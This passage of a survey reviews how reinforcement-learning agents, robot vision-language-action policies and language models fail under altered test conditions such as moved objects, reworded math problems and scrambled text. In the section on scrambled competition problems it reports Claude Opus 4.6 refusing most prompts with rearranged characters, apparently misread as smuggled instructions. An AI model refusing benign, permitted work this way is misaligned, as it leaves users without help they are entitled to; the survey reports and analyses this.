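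Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, trace this kind of failure to the use of absolute positions. In Asterix, a cauldron five steps to the player's right calls for the same move wherever the two are on the screen, but the coordinates are different in each place, so the network has to learn the move again and again. Their solution is to subtract the position of a chosen object, called the anchor, from every other position. In Atari games the anchor is usually the player. If the whole scene shifts by t, the shift cancels out:

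(p_object + t) − (p_anchor + t) = p_object − p_anchor

Agents trained on 13 games for 40 million frames and were then tested on HackAtari variants and on pictures with all their content shifted. Each test covered ten of the games. The table shows the typical drop in score. A transformer here is a network that can relate any object in the list to any other.

| Agent and input | HackAtari variants | Whole scene shifted |
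|---|---|---|
| PPO, screen image | 7% | 88% |
| Simple network, absolute positions | 62% | 44% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 7% | 5% |
| Transformer, absolute positions | 30% | 50% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 4% | 1% |

Subtraction guarantees that relative positions stay the same when the whole scene shifts, so the last column mainly confirms that the method works as designed. The results on the HackAtari variants are more informative because subtraction offers no such guarantee there. Relative positions also raised the transformer's scores in the original games, from about half the human reference level to slightly above it, though a few games such as Asterix account for much of that gain.

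The method depends on someone choosing the right anchor. In a simple game of tag, the transformer made 22.4 catches per episode with the player as the anchor, 1.4 with a fixed landmark and 0.7 with an irrelevant moving object. The method also needs a flawless list of objects, which the researchers read from the game's memory. If the list is always in the same order, a network can come to rely on that order. When Derstroff and colleagues shuffled the list without changing anything in the game, the simple network lost at least 85% of its score, whichever kind of position it was given, while the transformer was unaffected.

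### How the choice of variants affects the result

PPO lost only 7% on these variants, but it collapsed in 2025. Part of the difference comes from how the researchers calculated the loss. Derstroff and colleagues average the middle half of the results, which removes the worst failures along with the best scores, and they measure from the lowest possible score instead of from random play. The two studies also used different sets of games. Even in 2025, PPO scored higher than normal on six of the 32 variants. The average loss therefore depends on which changes the researchers pick as well as on the agent, and there is no natural list of changes from which to draw a fair sample.

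The JAXtari project addresses some of this by rebuilding more than 45 Atari games from scratch, so that researchers can edit the rules directly. They can move Kangaroo's ladders, penalise the player for punching or turn a bonus into a penalty. PPO agents trained on 15 of the rebuilt games again scored lower on most of the altered versions, including simplified ones. Some of the same researchers at the Technical University of Darmstadt worked on both studies, so this is not an independent replication, but it extends the finding to changes that memory edits can't produce.

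Delfosse and colleagues caution that a lower score is hard to interpret when a modification changes the objective or the best strategy. If punching monkeys now loses points, an agent that keeps punching is following the reward it trained on, and nothing on the screen shows that the reward has changed. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, dynamics and reward separately. By that standard, the agents' failures with the red paddle and the shifted shields are the clearest in the 2025 study, because those changes left the goal, the rules and the available points the same.

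## Robots that repeat their training movements, 2025 to 2026

Atari agents learn by trial and error over millions of frames. Practice on that scale is slow and expensive with a physical arm, so many robot policies learn instead from demonstrations, which are recordings of a person steering the robot through a task. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) describes how developers build vision-language-action models by taking a network already trained on images and text from the internet and training it further on robot demonstrations. At each step, the model receives camera images, the state of the arm and a written instruction, and outputs a short sequence of movements called an action chunk.

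This training, called imitation learning, needs no reward. Many current models do it by flow matching, which mixes a demonstrated chunk a with random noise x₀:

x_τ = (1 − τ) · x₀ + τ · a

Here τ lies between 0 and 1. The network learns to predict a − x₀, the direction from the noise to the demonstrated movement, and training penalises the squared error. To act, the model starts from fresh noise and follows its predictions in a few small steps. The penalty depends only on how well the movement matches the demonstration, not on which cues the network used.

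### Fifty demonstrations in one layout

The most widely used test for these models is LIBERO, a set of 130 simulated tasks such as putting a bowl on a cabinet. It has 50 demonstrations of each task, all in almost the same layout (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026, *RageVLA*). Published scores usually cover four suites of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long. Each task is tested with the same instruction, objects and goal as in training. Only the starting positions differ, by amounts that Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) call visually imperceptible in *LIBERO-PRO*. A high score therefore shows little beyond how well a model handles cases very close to its training examples.

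### Moved objects and misleading averages

LIBERO-PRO, released in October 2025, alters one thing at a time:

- the colour, texture or size of objects
- the wording of the instruction
- the surroundings, such as the table
- the positions of objects, by making some of them trade places
- the task itself, by changing the target object or the goal

Zhou and colleagues tested three models that succeed more than 90% of the time on the standard tasks. The table gives their leaderboard scores, averaged over the four suites.

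| Model | Appearance | Wording | Surroundings | Positions | Task | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 93% | 97% | 68% | 0% | 0% | 52% |
| π0 | 91% | 91% | 39% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| π0.5 | 96% | 96% | 53% | 21% | 1% | 53% |

The averages in the last column make the collapse hard to see. The demonstrated movement is still correct after a colour change or a rephrased instruction, so a policy that merely repeats it still succeeds. If such a policy were also undisturbed by new surroundings, it would score 100% on three alterations and 0% on the other two. Its average of 60% would be higher than that of any of these models.

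Later results show the same problem. *HABILIS Brain 0* (2026) reports an average of 51% across four kinds of change: 93% for wording, 72% for appearance, 18% for object positions and 21% for tasks. *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots* (2026) reports an average of 62%, with more even scores. Its model reached 57% for both object positions and tasks, but only 73% for wording and 60% for appearance, where π0.5 scores 96%.

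Zhou and colleagues also tested an arm that had learned to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket. When they replaced the bottle with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they left the spot empty, it grasped at the air. It moved nearly the same way as before when they replaced the instruction with a string of random letters. A model that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn the stove on failed when told to do both in one instruction.

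### Moved cameras and blank instructions

In the same month, *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. Changes to the camera's viewpoint and the arm's starting pose reduced performance most. π0's success rate fell from 94% to 16% when the viewpoint changed and to 7% when the starting pose changed. UniVLA's fell from 95% to 4% when the viewpoint changed.

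Some of these changes were large, such as moving the camera to twice its distance or swinging it around the scene by tens of degrees. Success also depended on which cameras the model used. OpenVLA-OFT, an improved OpenVLA with a second camera on the robot's wrist, still succeeded 60% of the time when the main camera's view changed, compared with 17% for a version without the wrist camera.

Adding unfamiliar objects to the scene did little harm to several models, but moving the target did a lot. Rewording the instruction also did comparatively little harm. To test whether this reflected good language understanding, Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction. Its success rate hardly changed in the Object suite but dropped sharply in the Long suite. They then changed the target, for instance from alphabet soup to tomato sauce in the same scene. The success rate fell almost to zero,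 and the arm tended to reach for the original object.

The robots had used the scene as a shortcut. Outside the Goal suite, each layout usually goes with one task, so a picture of the table is enough to identify the right movement.

### What the policies repeat

Zhou and colleagues describe these failures as rote memorisation of movements. *When Instructions Retrieve Trajectories* (2026), a closer study, supports a narrower account. In it, Chen, Hou and colleagues labelled 381 attempts by π0.5 at altered tasks. In 52% the arm carried out the original task, and in 15% it carried out another task from its training. In a few more it mixed familiar movements. In 27% it did what the new task required, or nearly so, and in only 4% it made no coherent movement.

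When the researchers moved the target by 10 cm, the arm followed it, so the policy was using its cameras to steer rather than retracing fixed coordinates. They then swapped the objects and also shifted them. In all nine of these trials, the arm tracked the object in the target's usual slot and ignored the one named in the instruction.

Singh and Kanjilal found that π0.5's success rate declined gradually as they moved the target object further away: about 91% at 7 cm, 60% at 14 cm, 7% to 11% at 28 cm and zero at 35 cm. This suggests that π0.5 was not replaying a fixed recording of the movement, which would have failed much sooner.

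Chen and colleagues also explain why imitation permits this. Write ℓ for the instruction, s for the scene and T for the task. In the training data, the instruction nearly always settles which task it is, so the remaining uncertainty is close to zero:

H(T | ℓ) ≈ 0

If all the demonstrations under one instruction also look alike, a policy can treat the instruction as a label for a stored family of movements:

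π(a | s, ℓ) = π(a | k(ℓ))

where k(ℓ) is the training instruction most similar to ℓ. This policy fits the demonstrations about as well as one that finds the named object in the scene. More of the same data didn't close the gap: when the researchers increased the training data from 25% to 100% of the original set, every score for swapped objects and changed tasks stayed at least 34 percentage points below the standard score.

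### Rearranged demonstrations and explicit positions

RageVLA, which Singh and Kanjilal presented in November 2026, changes both the data and what the policy receives. Their program cuts each demonstration into phases, such as approach and grasp, and ties each phase to one object. It then moves the object and carries the gripper's path along with it:

new gripper pose = (new object pose) · (old object pose)⁻¹ · (old gripper pose)

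A pose here is a matrix that encodes position and orientation. If the gripper originally came down on the left edge of a bowl, it comes down on the same edge after the bowl has moved and turned. The simulator runs every new trajectory, and the program keeps those that complete the task. The developers also moved tasks to other scenes and tables and added 20 paraphrases of each instruction. This produced 132,610 training trajectories in which objects are almost never in their original places. Domain randomisation similarly varies a simulator's settings.

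The policy receives the instruction, a list of the objects on the table and their positions, a summary of the camera image, and a more detailed code for the wrist view. A separate vision network produces the list, with a typical position error of less than 3 mm.

RageVLA averaged 55% on the tests with moved objects and changed tasks, while six earlier models averaged between 0% and 11%. It has 0.21 billion parameters, compared with 3.3 billion for π0.5.

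Singh and Kanjilal also checked whether the policy uses the positions. They gave each object on the list the position of another and left the camera images unchanged. In LIBERO's original Object layouts, success fell from 96.5% to 21.5%. A memorised movement would have worked best in those layouts, so the drop is strong evidence that the policy acts on the list. When they removed the list, success in the original layouts didn't change, but with swapped objects it fell from 96.5% to 69%. The policy can therefore partly make up for a missing list by using its other inputs.

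The developers are reporting on their own system, from one training run and only in simulation. They didn't test the new data and the new inputs separately, so either could account for most of the gain. They took no layouts from LIBERO-PRO, but random placement can produce the swapped layouts used in the test, so a swapped layout is no longer much of a distribution shift for RageVLA. The policy remained weak where they added no variety, scoring 45% in the Long suite with altered object appearance.

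The comparison with π0.5 also needs a correction. LIBERO-PRO changes the instruction inside a task's file but not the file's name, and the usual test programs read the instruction from the name. A model tested this way receives the old instruction, but the program scores it against the new goal. Singh and Kanjilal couldn't determine which leaderboard scores this affects. They cite an independent retest, posted in an online discussion, in which using the correct instruction raised π0.5's score on changed tasks from 4% to 26%.

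Chen and colleagues, who also corrected the instruction, measured about 26% on changed tasks and 27% on swapped objects. The fairer comparison is therefore 55% against roughly 26%. RageVLA's lead on changed tasks comes entirely from the Object and Long suites, and π0.5 scores two points higher in the other two.

### Other designs and their remaining losses

Chen and colleagues kept the model as it was and added demonstrations in which the same instruction requires a different movement. To make these, they mirrored or shifted the training scenes, and they trained on each original together with its altered version. Average success with swapped objects rose from 36% to 59%. On changed tasks it rose only from 21% to 28%, which makes sense because the new data varied the positions of objects much more than the tasks.

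The policy also has to be able to distinguish the scenes. In an early attempt, the researchers mirrored the Object scenes front to back, which changed the required movement but left the main landmarks in similar parts of the picture. Success on the standard tasks dropped from 94% to 24%.

Other groups have concentrated on the camera and the starting pose. The table compares results on LIBERO-Plus.

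| Model | Standard tasks | Camera changed | Starting pose changed | Objects added or moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, trained on all suites | 97.6% | 55.6% | 21.7% | 68.7% |
| The same model, retrained on varied data | not reported | 92.8% | 30.3% | 77.6% |
| π0.5 | 96.9% | 72.0% | 76.6% | 86.0% |
| MCF-Proto | 97.7% | 69.7% | 66.0% | 82.1% |
| JAM (Qwen3.5-2B) | 96.6% | 80.8% | 61.4% | 84.5% |
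| w²VLA | 88.6% | 9.8% | 59.9% | 67.3% |

The second row shows Fei and colleagues' remedy, which used more than 20,000 varied trajectories. It nearly solved the camera problem but barely helped with the starting pose.

*Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (Yang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) presents MCF-Proto, which predicts a rotated set of axes at each step and describes the robot's movement along those axes. Reaching for a handle can then have a similar description whichever way the handle faces.

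In *Vision-Language-Action or World-Action?*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained JAM to predict both the next movements and features of a camera image from later in the demonstration. They tested it on a fixed sample of 1,506 LIBERO-Plus cases, so small differences from the other rows mean little.

The w²VLA row shows that a model designed to handle one kind of change can still be vulnerable to another. Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) designed the model, described in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, to process the target's location separately from what to do with the target. The policy receives the location as a heat map over the camera image and learns which arm movement goes with which part of the image. That relationship no longer holds once the camera moves.

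Even the better designs score lower overall when the tasks change. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that the model ABot-M0 scored 96.75% on LIBERO and, without further training, 80% across all 10,030 LIBERO-Plus cases.

### Programs written by language models

The highest scores on LIBERO-PRO come from ASPIRE, a system that trains no policy network. Instead, a language model writes a program that calls ready-made functions for finding objects, planning a path and moving the arm. It runs the program in simulation, reads a log of each call with images from before and after, and fixes what went wrong. *ASPIRE* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 99% average success with Claude Opus 5.5 over 80 LIBERO-PRO tasks with moved objects or changed goals.

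Such a program looks up an object's position each time it runs, so it does not return to a position learned in training. The stronger models also changed their approach when the old one was blocked. In one altered task, the robot had to push a plate to the stove, but a bowl and a box were in the way. Opus 5.5's program moved them aside first and succeeded in 84% of layouts. GPT-6 Astra's program lifted the plate over them and succeeded in 62%, while the older Opus 4.6's program never succeeded.

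ASPIRE reached the 99% after practicing on the same kinds of alterations, so it is not a zero-shot result. *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (2026) explains that ASPIRE develops a separate program for each task and alteration, and debugs it on 15 layouts that contain the alteration. The final test uses 50 other layouts of the same kind. On one set of tasks with moved objects, this practice cost $12 to $18 per task for the most successful models, and weaker models reached only 15% to 59%.

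In a stricter test, Lu and colleagues let ASPIRE collect techniques on 90 other LIBERO tasks, then write one program for each altered Long task with no debugging. It succeeded 23% of the time with moved objects and 38% with changed tasks, compared with an average of 4% for earlier program-writing systems. The main experiments used Opus 4.6, so a stronger model may do better.

### Tests on physical robots

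Tests on physical robots are fewer and smaller than those in simulation, but they show the same repetition. Tsagkas and colleagues taught a physical SO-101 arm two skills with 16 demonstrations each, for instance turning a carrot by 90 degrees and moving a banana back by 5 cm. They then asked it to turn the banana by 90 degrees. In most trials of this kind, π0.5 went to the correct object but repeated the movement it had learned with that object.

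Across four pairs of skills, π0.5's score fell from 95.8% on familiar combinations to 38.2% on new ones, while w²VLA's fell from 95.1% to 91.7%. Choosing the right object earned a third of the points, so π0.5's 38.2% shows very little transfer of the skill itself.

In *Do Vision-Language-Action Foundation Models Generalize to Mobile Robot Navigation?* (2026), a model trained on simulated demonstrations steered a physical mobile robot without retraining. Changing the camera's viewpoint didn't affect the model's performance, as long as some camera could see the target and the robot started from a state within the training distribution.

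ASPIRE's techniques from simulation helped on a two-armed physical robot with different control software, though the language model still had to debug its programs there. With the techniques, its programs lifted a soda can in 19 of 20 trials, compared with 13 without them, and opened and pushed a drawer in 11 of 20, compared with none.

Chen and colleagues directly tested whether varied demonstrations help by training policies for a physical UR5e arm on 400 demonstrations each. The policy trained on a single layout succeeded in all 40 trials with that layout, but in only 3 of 40 with objects in new positions. A policy trained on demonstrations spread over four layouts succeeded in 30 of 40 trials with new positions, and one also trained on matched pairs of layouts succeeded in 35 of 40. None of the new positions appeared in any training layout.

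## Language models on reworded and renumbered problems, 2023 to 2026

The researchers who tested robot arms could pick new layouts because they knew which ones their policies had trained on, but researchers who test a language model rarely know what was in its training data. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token, or short piece of text. Its developers train it on much of the public web and seldom publish a full list of what they used, so an outsider can't easily tell whether a test question lies inside the training distribution, or whether it appeared in the training data.

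### Test questions that leak into training

Many standard tests are public. For example, anyone can copy questions from GSM8K, a set of over 8,000 grade-school word problems, onto a web page. If a later model trains on that page, the test questions have leaked into its training data and no longer work as a holdout set.

Suppose a model can solve a share a of new problems and has memorised the answers to a share c of the test. Its score is then

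c + (1 − c) · a

With a = 70% and c = 20%, the model scores 76%. If researchers change the numbers so that the memorised answers are wrong, the score drops to 70%. The lost 6 points are a generalisation gap in the ordinary sense. They show that the old score was inflated, but not that the model can't reason, since it still solves 70% of problems it has never seen.

ICLR Blogposts' *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* notes that many developers aren't open about the overlap between their training data and public tests. Outsiders can write new tests, such as unfamiliar chess positions or the invented games of ARC-AGI-3, or alter existing questions and see whether scores drop.

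### New names and new numbers

The mildest changes alter a problem's details but not the method of solving it. In one GSM8K problem, a child has 62 toys, of which 31 are building blocks, 8 are stuffed animals, 9 are stacking rings and the rest are bouncy balls. A variant might have 200 toys, including 60 blocks, 30 stuffed animals and 15 rings, but finding the number of bouncy balls still takes two additions and a subtraction.

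In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K questions into templates of this kind, generated 50 variants of each, and tested 25 models. The table gives the accuracy of seven of them. The last column is for variants that also contain an irrelevant sentence.

| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | Irrelevant sentence added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 | 42% | 30.5% | 10.1% |
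| Gemma2-9b-it | 87% | 79.1% | 22.3% |
| Phi-3.5-mini-instruct | 88% | 82.1% | 22.4% |
| Gemma2-27b-it | 92% | 88.3% | 30.0% |
| GPT-4o | 95% | 94.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-mini | 93% | 94.5% | 66.0% |
| o1-preview | 96% | 92.7% | 77.4% |

Changing only the names in the problems made little difference to average scores, while changing the numbers lowered them more. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that one explanation was leakage of test problems into the training data. They also hypothesised that the models imitate solution steps from their training data rather than reason logically.

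Most of the drops in the middle column are too small to support that much. A score of 88% on 100 questions has a standard error of √(0.88 × 0.12 / 100), or about 3.2 percentage points, so Phi-3.5-mini's loss of 5.9 points could be chance. The uncertainty may be even larger, since Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don’t Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, warn that the usual error bars are too narrow for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. When ICLR Blogposts compared each model's two scores, only three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the variants, and one did significantly better. The models as a group showed a weak tendency to do worse.

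Mirzadeh and colleagues found significant drops for most of the models they tested for this, but their method treated the score on the 100 original questions as exact. They have since acknowledged that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions. Their published table may also contain a mistake, because it gives the base and instruction-tuned versions of five models identical scores on the variants, although two of these pairs have quite different scores on the original questions. Two of the four significant differences, including the improvement, come from those two pairs.

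The new numbers also made the questions harder. In the toy problem, the template allows totals from 100 to 500, so it could never produce the original total of 62. An ICLR Blogposts article estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the template's numbers and 86.6% of the time with numbers closer to the original. If other templates have the same flaw, arithmetic errors could explain much of this model's drop in accuracy.

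Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models, which are models whose weights anyone can download. They fitted the equation

log-odds of a correct answer = α + β · V + u

where V is 1 for a variant and 0 for an original, and u is the difficulty of the template. β differed significantly from zero for eight models. The team then added a measure of how large the numbers in each question are, the sum of their base-10 logarithms. For the toy problem this is 5.1 in the original and 6.7 in the variant above. With number size taken into account, the difference was no longer significant for four of the eight models.

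A non-significant result doesn't prove that a model is unaffected, especially with only 100 templates. The causes also differed between models. Phi-2's accuracy loss disappeared when it could write a short program to do the arithmetic. Llama-3-8B often gave no answer when the prompt used an unfamiliar format. For all but two models, the team found a better explanation than patterns learned from training data.

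### Five smaller kiwis

Adding an irrelevant sentence to a problem does not change the answer, but it can lead a model to a wrong one. In one of Mirzadeh and colleagues' examples, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

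The losses in the last column of the table are far too large to be due to chance, and ICLR Blogposts found them statistically significant for all 25 models. Showing a model eight solved versions of the same question that left out the extra sentence generally didn't help.

One can still dispute what the models got wrong, because people seldom mention small kiwis for no reason, and a solver might assume that the question wants them left out. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026), an online post, tests this explanation. Apple, where most of Mirzadeh's team worked, had not released the questions with irrelevant sentences, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 new ones for the post. GPT-5.5 judged the added sentence truly irrelevant in only 117 of them. It accepted a sentence about a discount for orders larger than the one in the question, but rejected one saying that some of a player's three-point baskets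 were later ruled to be worth two.

GPT-4o, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 lost accuracy on the full set much as models had in 2024. They lost at most 2 percentage points on the 117 audited questions, a difference that could be due to chance. Ambiguous wording therefore probably explains much of the original effect.

However, the audit used a language model to classify sentences as irrelevant, and that model may have rejected the very sentences that mislead language models. A second model's classifications often differed and would have kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%, but the losses were close to zero on that selection too. Ambiguity also doesn't explain every error from 2024. One question gave current prices, asked for the current cost, and mentioned that prices had been 10% lower last year. The o1-preview model took 10% off the current prices.

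### A small edit that needs another method

Ten people sit at a round table, and three of them, chosen at random, give presentations. The chance that the three sit side by side is 10/120, or 1/12. In a changed version, they present in a set order, and the second presenter must sit between the first and the third. Only 20 of the 720 ordered choices of presenters meet this condition, so the chance falls to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered the changed version correctly in 10 of 20 attempts. In about three of the ten wrong answers, it treated the new condition as the old one and answered 1/12.

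The example comes from *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025). They took 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a collection from American school competitions, and wrote two variants of each. The simple variant can still be solved by the original method. The hard variant changes as few words as possible but makes that method fail. Both variants have a different answer from the original, so a memorised answer is always wrong.

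| Model | Original | Simple variant | Hard variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% |
| MetaMath-13B | 21.2% | 7.5% | 5.7% |

The strongest models scored almost as well on the simple variants as on the original problems. MetaMath-13B, by contrast, relied on memorisation. It solved 32% of the originals that came from MATH's published training set but only 7% of their simple variants. For problems from the test set, it solved 5% of the originals and 8% of the simple variants.

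The last column is harder to interpret because the hard variants are also more difficult mathematically, so a model that had never seen the originals would presumably do worse on them too. Witty and colleagues measured the added difficulty of each altered Amidar game by training new agents on it, but retraining a large language model without the original problems would be expensive.

Huang and colleagues examined samples of 20 errors and attributed 40% of o1-mini's and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to an old method or assumption that no longer applied. The samples are small and the classifications depend on the readers' judgement, but they are better evidence than the drop in score. The old method is a kind of shortcut, since it gives right answers on the original problem and the simple variant and fails only where the problem has changed in substance. Including the original problem and its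 solution in the prompt sometimes made the results worse, because the model copied the solution without adjusting it for the change.

### Answers that flip after trivial rewording

In *Fragile Reasoning*, Han, Rizk and Santosh (2026) reworded GSM8K problems without changing any numerical values. They replaced the names in 341 problems and changed the format of quantities in 336 others, for instance from "$5" to "5 dollars". They counted a flip when a model solved the original problem but got the reworded version wrong. Overall flip rates for three small open models ranged from 28.8% to 45.1%.

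| Model | Names changed | Number format changed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 27.3% | 63.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 23.5% | 43.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 18.2% | 39.6% |

A flip rate counts only the problems that went from right to wrong, so it can be larger than the loss of accuracy. Suppose rewording acts like a fresh attempt, and a model solves each version with probability p. The expected share of flips is then p(1 − p), which is 25% when p is one half, and the same share is expected to change from wrong to right. The flip rates for changed names are about this size, so they are compatible with no loss of average accuracy, although the models would still be unreliable on individual problems. No average loss would agree with Mirzadeh and colleagues' finding that new names alone did little harm.

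Chance of this kind can't explain the rates for number formats, which are well above 25%, but Mistral-7B's rate of 63.1% looks suspicious. Only a correct answer can flip, so the model must have solved at least 63.1% of those original problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues measured an accuracy of 56.2% for a later version of the model on the whole GSM8K test. The selection of problems, or the way the program picked out final answers, may have affected the result.

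Han and colleagues also looked for where in each network the wrong answer arose. For 60 flipped problems per model, they replaced some of the network's internal values with those from the original wording, one layer at a time. This restored the right answer in 43 cases for Llama-3-8B, three for Mistral-7B and none for Qwen2.5-7B, so the same failure apparently has different internal causes in different models.

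All three models date from 2023 or 2024 and have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the figures are weak evidence about larger or newer ones. The problem also occurs outside arithmetic. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) reports that small changes of phrasing caused large drops in performance on tests of whether a model can keep track of what another person believes.

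### Scrambled competition problems

Rewriting a problem can make it ambiguous or change its difficulty. Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reasoning Benchmark*, avoided this by scrambling the text in ways a simple program can reverse. One of their 13 alterations spells every word backwards, so "least prime number" becomes "tsael emirp rebmun". Others write the text along a winding path through a grid, mix in a second problem word by word, or insert "not not" before adjectives and numbers. The prompt includes the decoding rule when one is needed.

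Eight models were tested on altered problems from the 2024 and 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition. Averaged over the alterations, GPT-5.4's score fell by 3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. The open models did much worse, with average losses of up to 54%, and some scored zero on particular scramblings.

A low score here can come from failing to decode the text or failing to solve the problem. Decoding is an obstacle for a language model because its tokens are often whole words, and a word spelt backwards breaks into unfamiliar fragments. The direction of the text also matters. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% on the 2024 problems when they were written along the rows of a grid, and 65% when the same text was written in columns. The open model Qwen3-30B fell from 16% to about 1%. The mathematics was identical, so the extra loss must come from reading the grid or from the effect of that work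 on later reasoning.

The researchers separated these two effects by giving models several ordinary problems in one prompt and scoring only the last answer. The problems needed no decoding, but all the open models did worse on the last one than when given it alone. Long earlier work can therefore interfere with later reasoning, which may contribute to the lower scores on scrambled text.

Each answer could use at most 32,000 tokens, and running out also counted as failure. On text written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B used 27,000 tokens on average and solved nothing, so a higher limit might have helped in some cases. Qwen3-30B used only 13,000 on vertical text and solved almost nothing, so the limit is not the main explanation there.

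Claude Opus 4.6 lost 52% on average, almost as much as the weakest open models, but its loss came from refusing most of the prompts that involved rearranged characters. Golikov and colleagues suspect that its safety training or filters misclassified these prompts as attempts to smuggle in forbidden instructions, though they didn't test this. A model that could solve 95% of the problems but refuses half of them would score 47.5%, the same as a model that attempts everything and gets more than half wrong. Both are failures for a user, but they need different remedies, and a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have solved the problem.

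### Typing errors and false premises

Other tests also found that stronger models perform better than weaker ones on altered problems when the problems remain clear. The Ramanujan Machine project tested models on symbolic mathematics by changing numbers and symbols or inserting expressions equal to 1, such as sin²x + cos²x. Success rates fell by up to 70% for some models, while o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash held up well.

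Typing errors are a partial exception. *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that simulated keyboard slips lowered GPT-5.4's average accuracy by 14.7 percentage points in its thinking mode, in which the model reasons at length before answering. This was the largest drop among the leading systems tested, although GPT-5.4 did about equally well on clean text with or without thinking mode. Accuracy fell most on grade-school mathematics. The result may be consistent with GPT-5.4's small loss on scrambled text, because typing errors follow no rule and can destroy information, unlike reversible scrambling, which comes with a rule and preserves every character. The samples were small, at 100 questions.

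Averages can hide which problems a model solves reliably. *Easy to Solve, Hard to Break?* (2026), from November, works with a measure for single problems. Let a₀ be a model's accuracy over repeated attempts at the original and a_φ its accuracy after a change of type φ. The measure is the largest drop over seven types:

Δ = max (a₀ − a_φ)

Among problems the model always solves in their original form, a solution counts as robust if Δ is at most 0.10 and as spurious if it is at least 0.25. Δ uses the worst result from seven types of change, so it reveals a weakness to one type that an average would dilute. But using the worst result, and only for problems with a perfect starting score, also inflates Δ by chance. One of the seven types adds a premise that contradicts the rest of the problem, so the right response is that no solution exists. Missing that contradiction is a different fault from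 being misled by a new name.

The same difficulty affects a broader test from September 2026. *The Marathon of Scientific Reasoning* (Lyu, Ma and colleagues) split 620 scientific problems into tasks of 3 to 13 dependent steps, introduced 13 kinds of disturbance during those steps, and ran eight models on both the original and disturbed versions. Models that did better on the original tasks sometimes lost more accuracy under disturbance, and an error could stay hidden for several steps before it affected the result.

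Some of these disturbances only change the wording, for example by substituting an equivalent technical term. Others remove a condition the problem needs, supply a false premise or recommend an unsuitable method. Disturbances to the reasoning steps lowered task success most. Because the test mixes these types, a model's overall drop in task success reflects both sensitivity to wording and a tendency to accept false information, so it can't be used to estimate the drop when only the wording changes.

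## Language models in unfamiliar positions and new games, 2025 to 2026

A reworded school problem still resembles many problems in a language model's training data. Models have more trouble with situations that their training barely covered. In November 2025 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs the research company Safe Superintelligence, argued that AI models "generalize dramatically worse than people" in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*.

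Sutskever was trying to explain why models that did well on difficult tests made strange mistakes in ordinary work. For example, a model might introduce a second bug while fixing the first, then bring back the first while fixing the second.

Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem there is, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expected the second student to have the better career. Sutskever said models are like the first student because developers collect every competition problem they can find and then generate more.

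He also suspected that developers model their training tasks on the tests. Developers choose the tasks for further training by reinforcement learning, and they want good test scores when they release a model. If they base those tasks on the tests, the training becomes more like the tests but not necessarily more like the work that users bring. New questions in the style of the tests would not expose the problem, because the model has trained on that style.

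Sutskever gave no measurements, and his company has a commercial interest in the view that current methods lack something. He argued that evolution may have prepared people for seeing and moving, which could explain why a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours. But evolution is very unlikely to have prepared them for mathematics or programming, which they also learn reliably, so he thinks people have a better general method of learning.

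This argument combines two possible weaknesses. A system may need far more practice than a person, and it may cope poorly when conditions change. It could have the first weakness without the second, and tests on unfamiliar tasks mainly measure the second.

### Chess positions that no game would produce

In chess, researchers can vary how familiar a position is without seeing a model's training data, because databases record how often each position has occurred. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, made three sets of 500 positions:

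- Familiar positions occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between strong players.
- Near-familiar positions come from ten random legal moves by each side from the normal start, and don't appear in the database.
- Random positions have the two kings and up to ten other pieces a side on random squares, in arrangements that the rules allow.

Each model received a position as a line of text and had to name the best move. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, valued the position before and after that move, in hundredths of a pawn:

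loss = min(max(0, value before − value after), 1000)

A move with a loss below 10 is about as good as the engine's own choice, and one with a loss far above 100 is a blunder. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000.

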